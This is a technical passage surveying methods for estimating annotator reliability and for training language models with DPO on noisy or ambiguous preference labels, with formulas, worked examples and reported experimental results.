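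If $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer on item $i$, the two repeated steps are

$$T_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}, \qquad C^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

where the sums cover only the items that annotator $j$ labelled. This is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for models with hidden variables.

The first formula can give the minority answer the higher probability. Suppose annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 choose A, B and B, and both answers are equally common. If A is right, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be right, with a probability of 0.8. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the one with 0.9.

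The method has to estimate those accuracies, though, and it starts by treating the majority label as correct. The next table shows its progress with unlimited labels from these three annotators, using one accuracy per person for simplicity.

| Estimates | Annotator 1 | Annotators 2 and 3 | Chance that annotator 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 0.82 | 0.76 | 31% |
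| After one update | 0.78 | 0.70 | 41% |
| After five updates | 0.77 | 0.64 | 51% |
| Correct values | 0.90 | 0.60 | 80% |

EM takes hundreds of updates to get close to the correct values. In general, it is guaranteed only to reach a solution that small changes can't improve, though Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew when Dawid and Skene were writing whether the labels determine a unique solution, but later researchers proved that they do under certain conditions.

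### What a confusion matrix adds

A confusion matrix can distinguish a biased but informative annotator from a useless one. Suppose responses appear in random order, and one annotator clicks the first response 90% of the time whichever is better. Both rows of the matrix are the same, so this annotator's votes don't affect the estimate of which response is better. Another annotator clicks the first response 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Their vote for the first response is weak evidence that it is better, but their vote for the second is strong evidence, because they choose the second 60% of the time when it is better and only 5% of the time when it is worse.

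The probability that a label is correct also depends on how common each category is. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1, but the probability that the item belongs to it is only 11%, partly because 80% of items belong to category 2. If the categories were equally common, the probability would be 34%, still below half because the dissenting annotator is the most accurate.

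Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It assigned a high probability to one meaning in most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Those probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, however, and would be just as high if many workers made the same mistake.

The basic method also ignores item difficulty. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes annotators behave the same way throughout and that an item affects their answers only through its true label. An annotator who happens to be given the closest pairs will therefore look unreliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) summarises an extension called GLAD, which sets the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(\alpha_j b_i)$, where $\alpha_j$ is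 the annotator's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the item is. This has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with ability in place of the rationality parameter and easiness in place of the gap between responses.

### When agreement misleads

The method needs annotator identities and items labeled by more than one annotator, so it can't be used on most public preference datasets. It also needs annotators' errors to be independent of each other given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the key assumption and as a simplification of reality.

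Suppose three of five annotators always choose the longer response, which is better half the time, while the other two judge carefully and are right 90% of the time. Because the first three always agree, the labels fit best if those three are perfect and the careful two are guessing, so the method will rate the longer response as better every time. Hard items can cause the same problem even when annotators share no habit. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

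A group of annotators who agree with each other can look like the experts even when they are a minority. If three of ten annotators always agree and the other seven are independent but right only 60% of the time, the three will be rated the most reliable, whatever standard they apply. If the seven are right 90% of the time, they will be rated the most reliable instead. Three people with a different taste who side with the majority on 60% of pairs then get an estimated accuracy of about 0.6, and a single majority annotator outweighs all three together. The method treats their taste as error, which may be reasonable for questions of fact, but on questions of values it favors one group's values over another's without anyone having decided that it should.

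### From labels to comparisons

Dawid-Skene treats each preference pair as a separate item. Crowd-BT, which Chen and co-authors published in 2013, instead adds annotator reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Each item has a score $s$, and each annotator has a probability $\eta_j$ of reporting a comparison the right way round:

$$P_j(A \text{ beats } B) = \eta_j\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

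In Crowd-BT, an annotator with an $\eta$ of 1 follows Bradley-Terry, one with 0.5 guesses, and one with 0 reverses every answer. If A leads by 1 point, an annotator with an $\eta$ of 0.9 picks it 68% of the time, and that figure never exceeds 90%, however large the lead. In the Boltzmann model, even a poor annotator becomes almost perfect when the gap is large enough, so Crowd-BT is better suited to people who sometimes click the wrong button.

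Because the scores link different pairs, annotators need not judge the same ones. If others prefer A to B and B to C, their labels are evidence about an annotator who compared only A with C. Most preference datasets lack such chains, because each response appears in only one pair. The model also fits a reliable crowd and a reversed one equally well, since changing the sign of every score and replacing every $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ leaves all the probabilities the same.

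### Weighting preference pairs by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene directly to preference pairs, with three possible labels: first response, second response or tie. They use the most probable true label for training and drop pairs where that label is a tie. They also weight the remaining pairs in the DPO loss by how strongly reliable annotators agree. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, ignoring ties, and $H(P)$ is its entropy in bits, the weight is

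$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1 - H(P)}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, more than half the weight of a unanimous vote.

One of their datasets was MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. For DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report these win rates against older GPT-4 models on two tests of general requests:

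| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary DPO without the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid-Skene labels. But the method also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so it removed many more disputed pairs than ordinary aggregation. On Arena-Hard, dropping pairs based on annotators' stated confidence worked almost as well as the Dawid-Skene labels alone. A better control would drop the same number of pairs, choosing the most evenly split, without estimating anyone's reliability. Results also varied by model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.1 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score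 by 1.1.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, as if every first label came from one person and every second label from another. The method still raised Llama's AlpacaEval score under DPO from 28.8% to 31.8%. They conclude that the positions capture real differences in annotation behaviour. However, some tasks had no more than three annotators, so the later positions cover a different set of tasks, which could by itself produce such differences. The improvement without real identities also suggests that much of the method's benefit may come from removing disputed pairs.

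Individual reliability scores also need careful interpretation, because a low score can result from too little data instead of poor judgement. On MultiPref, individual scores averaged 0.65, and scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

### Learning reliability together with the model

When every item has only one label, there is no vote to correct. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by letting the model in training play the part of the other annotators. For a task with $K$ possible labels, they assume that annotator $j$'s label follows the model's prediction with weight $e_j$ and is otherwise a random guess:

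$$P(y \mid x, j) = e_j\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - e_j}{K}$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ and every annotator's expertise value $e_j$ together. If an annotator's labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else, their $e_j$ falls, and their later labels have less influence.

The researchers tested REALM on four text-classification datasets with labels from real people. In each, they kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels (150 of each for WikiAttack, a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia). The largest gain was on WikiAttack with one label per comment, where accuracy rose from 84.7% with ordinary training to 92.4% with REALM. When training used all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, against 91.6% for Dawid-Skene followed by ordinary training and 84.9% for a majority vote. Over the three datasets with mixed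 annotators, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. On GoEmotions, whose trained raters were about equally good, the difference was between −0.2 and 0.4 points. The larger gains come from annotator pools with an artificially wide spread of ability, so gains would probably be smaller with a typical workforce.

In simulations, Ghiasvand and colleagues also found a case in which Dawid-Skene fails badly. One annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, Dawid-Skene led to an accuracy of 19.4%, compared with 44.9% when training ignored who gave each label and 56.6% for REALM. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the two weak annotators were worse than chance, although the paper describes them as nearly random. If their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree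 with each other on 28% of questions and with the good annotator on only 12%, which makes the good annotator look like the unreliable one. This failure is expected when most annotators are worse than chance, and it is little evidence of how Dawid-Skene would perform with annotators who simply guess.

REALM has no published test on preference pairs, and it is weak on choices between two options. If an annotator picks A 90% of the time on some kind of item, the model may give A a probability of 90% and the annotator may be perfect ($e = 1$), or the model may give A a probability of 100% and $e$ may be only 0.8. On a test with two options per question, REALM gave the annotator who was right 90% of the time an average expertise of only 0.28. It still improved accuracy on that test, and WikiAttack also has only two labels, so the expertise estimates may be good enough for weighting labels even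 where they are poor estimates of annotator accuracy.

### Ordinary users as annotators

Chatbot users sometimes see two answers to their own question and click the better one. They know what they wanted, but many click carelessly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user who pays attention a share $\eta$ of the time picks it with probability

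$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

With a $\mu$ of 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness $\eta$ of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. An EM procedure estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's level, without needing any two users to judge the same item. Developers must know $\mu$, or at least restrict it, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be attentive with a $\mu$ of 0.6 or inattentive with a $\mu$ of 1.

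Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, using a reward model to generate the attentive answers. They trained a model with DPO on the most attentive 80% of users. For two mixes of users, its win rate over the untrained model rose from 63% to 67% and from 58% to 64% on UltraFeedback prompts, and from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68% on HelpSteer3 prompts.

The benefit of filtering depends on the gap between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not improve the win rate, although perfect knowledge of each user's attentiveness would have raised it from 59% to 67%. With filtering, the win rate was 64% for both a moderate gap ($\mu = 0.74$) and a very large one ($\mu = 0.98$).

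Simulated users differ only in attention. Real users may prefer the weaker model's shorter answers, or ask questions that both models answer equally well, and the formula would classify them as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account, which would help when users ask about different subjects but less when they have different tastes.

### Checking annotators directly

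Developers who employ annotators can also test them. They can mix in questions with known answers (often called gold questions), repeat earlier questions, or have an expert label some of the same pairs. Cai and Li point out that the first two methods don't suit ordinary users, because a platform doesn't choose their questions and can't make them answer twice.

Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's works poorly when careful people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator as paying attention to a share $\eta$ of pairs and tossing a coin on the rest. When attentive, the annotator chooses as a randomly drawn member of the population would. If 70% of people prefer one response, two attentive people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An annotator who is attentive on 80% of such pairs agrees with the expert 56.4% of the time, which is 1.6 points less than a fully attentive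 annotator would, and a difference that small is very hard to detect.

The table roughly compares the methods using the study's formulas. The last column gives the number of checks needed to tell full attention from 80% attention, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other.

| Check | Agreement at full attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, on pairs where 98% of people agree | 98% | 88% | about 60 |
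| Repeated pairs, if attentive people repeat 95% of choices | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Repeated pairs, if attentive people repeat 68% of choices | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| Expert review, on pairs that split people 70 to 30 | 58% | 56% | about 10,000 |

The researchers also calculated the minimum number of checks that any test would need, even a test given the share of people who prefer each response. On three of four real preference datasets, the minimum was 100 to 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a company that has enough expert time for that many checks might as well have the experts do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

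Repeated questions compare each person only with themselves, which avoids the problem of varied tastes. The advantage depends on how often careful people give the same answer twice. The 68% in the table comes from the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If its participants were paying full attention, repeated questions need far more checks than the study's more optimistic examples suggest, though still fewer than expert review of divided pairs.

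Gold questions on clear pairs detect inattention, but they reveal little about an annotator's judgement on close pairs, and annotators may learn to recognise the gold questions. Repeated questions don't catch anyone who always picks the longer response, because that rule gives the same answer every time. An expert who reads the pairs can catch this habit, but may also object to a legitimate preference. Gold questions therefore seem the best way to find careless annotators, and expert time seems best reserved for questions that have a correct answer.

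### Paying for measured quality

*How Humans Help LLMs* also examines how to base pay on such a check. The company can't see how much attention an annotator gives each pair, and attention takes effort. In the simplest contract, the annotator receives a base wage, plus a bonus for giving the same answer twice on at least $k$ of $n$ repeated pairs.

Suppose 100 pairs are repeats, attentive people repeat 95% of their choices, and the bonus requires 90 matches. A fully attentive annotator earns the bonus about 99% of the time. At 90% attention the chance is roughly 65%, and at 80% it is about 16%. The contract therefore gives people near the threshold a strong reason to take more care. It gives someone at 30% attention little reason to try slightly harder, because their chance of the bonus would still be almost zero at 50%.

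The alternative is a linear contract, in which pay rises with every matching pair. The researchers measure both against an ideal in which the company observes attention directly. With $n$ checks that each carry Fisher information $I$ about attention, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks as

$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n \log n}}, \qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss to about 44% of its original value under the bonus contract and to 25% under the linear one. No other type of contract improves on the linear rate. A more informative check raises $I$, which reduces the loss under both contracts.

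These results assume an annotator who knows the contract, dislikes risk and can only judge carefully or guess. Real annotators can also follow an easy rule consistently. Someone who always picks the longer response would earn the full bonus for answering repeated questions the same way, with hardly any effort, so a company that pays for consistency would also need some questions on which the longer response is clearly worse.

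## How wrong labels affect training, and losses that allow for them

When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, developers can't weight annotators by reliability, but they can still allow for mistakes in the loss function. The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability $e$ of pointing the wrong way, which is the flip rate. If a share $p$ of attentive annotators would choose response A over response B, the share of labels that favour A is

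$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

This is the Crowd-BT formula with the same reliability, $1-e$, for every annotator. It can be rearranged as $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so flips move every choice probability towards one half. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 90% becomes 74%, and one of 60% becomes 56%. A model trained on these labels learns smaller score differences, which fall in log-odds from 2.20 to 1.05 in the first case and from 0.41 to 0.24 in the second. But the better response still gets most of the labels whenever $e$ is below one half, so with enough data the model learns the right order.

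### Errors tied to a feature

Real mistakes are less evenly spread. Many fall on pairs of responses that are close in quality, as the Boltzmann model predicts. These mistakes also shrink the learned differences in score, but the better response still scores higher. Errors tied to a feature of the responses, such as length, can reverse that order.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use a more general formula with a separate flip rate for each direction:

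$$q = (1-e_A)\,p + e_B\,(1-p)$$

Here $e_A$ is the chance that a preference for A is labeled B, $e_B$ is the reverse, and both can vary from pair to pair. Suppose annotators who prefer the longer response always choose it, but those who prefer the shorter one choose the longer one by mistake 40% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of attentive people prefer the better response, which is the longer one in half of the pairs. The overall flip rate is then 20%, so these errors can be compared fairly with random flips at a 20% rate.

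| | Attentive people who prefer the better response | Labels for it with random flips | Labels for it with length errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is shorter | 80% | 68% | 48% |
| Better response is longer | 80% | 68% | 88% |

More data would make the 48% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 80%. Random flips cancel out because they favour short responses as often as long ones, while the length errors all favour long responses. The trained model would slightly prefer the worse response when it is longer, and would overestimate the margin when the better response is longer.

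### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Researchers measure the damage from wrong labels by deliberately corrupting some labels and training on the result. An early example is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The researchers trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, T5-Large, wrote pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, and the researchers labelled each pair by those scores, with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong. They then trained T5-Large on the labelled pairs with DPO and used the same reward model to compare it with its starting version.

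Below a noise rate of 30%, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat its starting version at a noise rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made it worse. The flip formula helps explain the sudden drop. Going from 10% to 20% noise reduces the remaining signal, $1-2e$, by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to zero.

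Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of label noise: random flips, noise that followed the Boltzmann model, and a random error added to each response's score before comparing the two. At equal noise rates, all three did about the same harm. Neither a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model nor more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, prevented this harm.

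Gao and colleagues count any disagreement with the order of the reward model's scores as noise, which is a broad definition. The settings they list imply that an annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using the true scores, would count as wrong on a little over 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs. The 20% to 40% noise rates they collect from earlier work therefore probably include much ordinary uncertainty about close pairs.

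A more recent experiment found damage at lower rates. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) swapped 5% to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-generated preferences, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the result. They compared the trained models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO that gives pairs different weights, won 51% of comparisons with 5% of labels swapped and 34% with 30% swapped. Another variant, γ-PO, adjusts the target lead for each pair, and its win rate fell from 52% to 31% over the same range. The test had only 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The comparison model is also harder to beat than the untrained starting model Gao and colleagues used, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

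Swapping labels at random can't show how real annotators' mistakes affect training, because annotators may err more on some subjects than others or share a preference for long answers. Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise hardly matters, but in all three types they tried, the better response still got most of the labels on every kind of pair. Their finding therefore doesn't extend to errors tied to a feature such as subject or length. A swapped label also isn't always an error, since it is as valid as the original when people are evenly divided on a pair.

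In datasets with human labels, the swaps also add to existing errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and researchers swap a random 20%, 32% of the labels end up wrong rather than 40%, because some swaps correct a mistake. Studies that report only the injected rate understate the noise.

### Two corrected losses for DPO

Write $m$ for the margin by which a model trained with DPO favours the response marked as chosen, so that the ordinary loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. On a single pair, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a wrong label keeps pushing the model the wrong way for as long as training continues. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite order:

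$$L_{\text{cons}} = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, which is zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The best margin for a single label is therefore 2.20 when the assumed flip rate $e$ is 0.1, 1.39 when it is 0.2 and 0.41 when it is 0.4. If the margin in favour of the chosen response is already 2 and $e$ is 0.2, the conservative loss reduces the margin, whereas ordinary DPO would increase it further.

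The conservative loss limits the harm from any one label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips on the average. Suppose 90% of people prefer the more accurate answer across many similar pairs. Flips reduce the share of labels favoring that answer to 74%, and the conservative loss applies the same shrinkage again, so the model learns a preference of 64%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the average instead. They subtract the loss for the opposite order and divide by $1-2e$:

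$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) + e\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, let $L_+$ be the ordinary loss for the correct order and $L_-$ the loss for the wrong one. The label is correct with probability $1-e$, so the expected robust loss is

$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)L_+ - eL_-}{1-2e} + e\,\frac{(1-e)L_- - eL_+}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,L_+ = L_+$$

The terms with $L_-$ cancel, and the fraction in front of $L_+$ equals 1. On average, training on flipped labels with this loss is the same as training on clean labels with the ordinary one. In the example above, the model would learn the correct 90% from labels that give 74%.

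The two corrections change DPO in opposite directions. Since $-\log\sigma(-m)$ equals $-\log\sigma(m) + m$, they simplify to

$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\log\sigma(m) + e\,m, \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$$

The conservative loss adds a constant pull towards smaller margins, while the robust loss adds a constant push towards larger ones. This push makes the model worse when it applies to flipped labels, but correct labels outnumber them, so the average movement is in the right direction. On a single pair, however, the robust loss has no minimum. To keep the margins from growing too large, the method relies on similar pairs sharing features in the network, so that their labels oppose each other, or on training ending early enough.

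Removing the bias makes the individual losses much more variable. With a correct margin of 2 and an $e$ of 0.2, the robust loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 0.13, the same as the loss on a clean label, with a standard deviation of 1.33. At an $e$ of 0.4, the standard deviation is 4.9. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the bound on the trained model's error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$, compared with clean labels. At a flip rate of 20%, this factor is 1.67, and developers would need about 2.8 times as many pairs to offset it. At 40%, the factor is 5 and they would need 25 times as many. Leaving out the division by $1-2e$ wouldn't help, because accuracy falls when flipped labels cancel correct ones, and multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which model minimises it.

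### Why both losses need the flip rate

Single labels don't reveal the value of $e$. If 74% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the more detailed response, perhaps 74% of people prefer it and nobody made a mistake, or perhaps 90% prefer it and 20% of the labels are wrong. A bad guess at $e$ can do harm. Suppose 70% of people prefer a response and the true flip rate is 10%, so 66% of labels favour it. A developer who assumes a rate of 30% in the robust loss will train the model towards a preference of 90%.

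Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the flip rate is known, but in practice they choose it by testing several values on held-out data. This can work even if the held-out labels are themselves flipped at random at some rate $e$. A model that orders a share $a$ of clear pairs correctly will match a share $e + (1-2e)a$ of their labels, so the most accurate model still scores highest. The method fails when errors depend on a feature of the answers, because the held-out labels then contain the same bias as the training labels.

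The robust loss can make such errors worse. In the example with length errors, the overall flip rate is 20%, so a developer might reasonably set $e$ to 0.2. Good short responses get 48% of the labels, which the correction would lower to 47%. Good long responses get 88%, which it would raise to 113%, an impossible probability, and the margin would grow for as long as training continued.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a task that suits them. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave the true reward, which was higher for more positive text. The researchers trained on 10,000 pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, after flipping 40% of the labels. The table shows the average reward after training, for DPO and for a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

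| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered most or all of the performance lost to flipped labels. The conservative loss improved the reward model but made DPO worse. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, Llama-2-7B improved on its starting version by 51.2% with the robust loss, 45.8% with ordinary DPO and 39.2% with the conservative loss.

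### Learning a weight for each pair

A loss with a single flip rate assigns every label the same chance of being wrong, even when some are obviously correct and others are obvious mistakes. A developer can instead estimate how much to trust each pair's label. In meta-reweighted DPO, which Qu and colleagues published in July 2026, a small second network learns to make these estimates during training.

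The method starts from a property of weighted DPO. If labels for A have weight $g_A$ and labels for B have weight $g_B$, the best margin in favour of A is

$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g_A}{g_B}$$

The right ratio of weights therefore cancels any shift that wrong labels cause, even when the errors follow a feature. If 90% of people prefer A but only 74% of labels favour it, labels for A need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for B. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a system could find this ratio by checking its weights against clean labels. Because clean labels are often unavailable, they substitute a test of consistency:

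1. The small network gives each training pair a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the language model's current margin on the pair and the sum of the two responses' implied rewards.
2. The language model takes a trial step of weighted DPO.
3. The trial model judges other pairs twice, once with the original prompt and once with a version machine-translated into Chinese and back. The responses stay the same. If the model is at least 60% sure of its verdict on the original prompt, that verdict becomes the target for the reworded one.
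4. The small network adjusts its weights so that a trial step would have brought the verdicts closer to those targets. The language model then takes its real step with the new weights.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's early project (TL;DR) and on HH, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared their models' answers to 800 prompts with those of models trained by ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. The paper reports wins minus losses, which are converted to win rates in the table by counting each tie as half a win.

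| Win rate against ordinary DPO | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 39.1% | 37.8% | 42.6% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 45.4% |
| Robust DPO | 66.4% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 62.6% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 72.2% | 75.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ | 72.1% | 76.5% | 68.3% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 60.0% |
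| Learned weights, no clean labels | 73.8% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 80.4% | 62.0% |
| Learned weights, small checked set | 70.7% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 61.4% |

The learned weights beat Dr.DPO in all six columns, but only two of the gains exceed the margin of error of roughly 3 points. They clearly beat a fixed rule that uses $\sigma(m)$ as the weight only in those same two columns. Training the small network on 256 or 512 pairs that three language models had checked gave similar results, so the consistency test seems to be an adequate substitute for a small checked set.

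Robust DPO also did well, although the researchers gave it and conservative DPO the exact rate at which they had flipped labels, which a developer wouldn't know. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO every time. Noise may not explain all of these differences. All the methods trained for one pass over the data with the same settings, and the conservative loss shrinks margins while the robust loss enlarges them. If one pass was too short for ordinary DPO, a loss that enlarges margins would do better even on clean labels. Tuning the length of training separately for each method would test this.

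The average weights show how well the small network detected flips. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33, which cut the flipped labels' share of the total weight from 20% to 10%. With 40% flipped, their share fell to 33% on TL;DR but only to 39% on HH. The weights can have removed very little noise there, so the 62% win rate on HH must come mostly from something else.

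Qu and colleagues report no results without added flips, so it is unclear whether the method helps or harms training on an unmodified dataset. The consistency test also has the same weakness as repeating questions to annotators, since a model that always prefers the longer response will pass it.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

Giving a wrong label less weight wastes information, since the opposite label would be right. Reversing the label uses that information, but if the two responses are equally good, neither direction is right. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore trains the model in the recorded direction when a label is clean, in the opposite direction when it is flipped, and towards a margin of zero when the responses are tied.

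The evidence is the model's own margin. PLC-DPO subtracts a running average of recent margins from it and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin $z$. The three cases then get the scores

$$s_{\text{clean}} = c_1 + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{flip}} = c_2 - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = c_3 - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

where the constants $c$ set the starting weights and the constants $\tau$ set how fast the weights respond to $z$. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With equal starting weights and Cho and colleagues' main settings for $\tau$, a pair one standard deviation above average is 91% clean, 2% flipped and 6% tied. One standard deviation below average, the first two figures change places. At exactly average, each case gets a third.

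PLC-DPO mixes the losses for the three cases according to these weights, then mixes the result with ordinary DPO. The correction gets more weight when one case clearly dominates. PLC-DPO switches it off for the first 7% of training, when the margins carry little information.

Cho and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets they regard as fairly clean, Nectar and ORPO-mix. The table shows average win rates, on three sets of prompts, against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering. RE-PO weights both the recorded preference and its reverse, but has no separate case for ties.

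| Training labels | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, original | 50.0% | 25.9% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Nectar, 20% flipped | 56.5% | 56.5% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| Nectar, 30% flipped | 72.3% | 69.3% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| ORPO-mix, original | 50.9% | 50.3% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flipped | 60.5% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flipped | 69.5% | 68.7% | 49.8% | 51.9% |

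With no added noise, PLC-DPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO, and its advantage grew with the flip rate. ROPO was almost as good on flipped labels but did badly on the original Nectar labels. Dr.DPO gained only a few points at most, compared with 12 to 26 points in Qu and colleagues' study, so the benefit of a method evidently depends on the model, the data and the training settings. (Cho and colleagues also list a baseline called rDPO, but cite it to a paper on response length, so it may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.)

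On the original UltraFeedback labels, PLC-DPO won 60.7% of comparisons on average across three models and seven tests, ahead of ROPO at 59.6%. PLC-DPO may have corrected errors in the labels, since a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of them in a held-out sample. But the same reward model also judged the comparisons, so its biases could explain part of the gain. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced it as the judge of Qwen2.5-7B's responses, the win rate fell from 76.9% to 61.3% on one test. On another, the win rate was 61.4% with the reward model and 56.8% with Claude on a subset of the prompts.

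The evidence for the separate tie case is mixed. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and RE-PO won 51.6%. But in a test on a smaller model, removing the tie case lowered PLC-DPO's results by only 1.4 points on average, while removing the flip case lowered them by 7.3. The tie weights respond only weakly to ties. They averaged 0.094 on the inserted ties and 0.084 on other pairs, and the flip weight separated the two groups better. In MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 on pairs where annotators were unanimous and 0.100 on pairs where most of them called a tie. Much of the benefit on tied pairs may therefore come from weaker or reversed training on doubtful labels in general.

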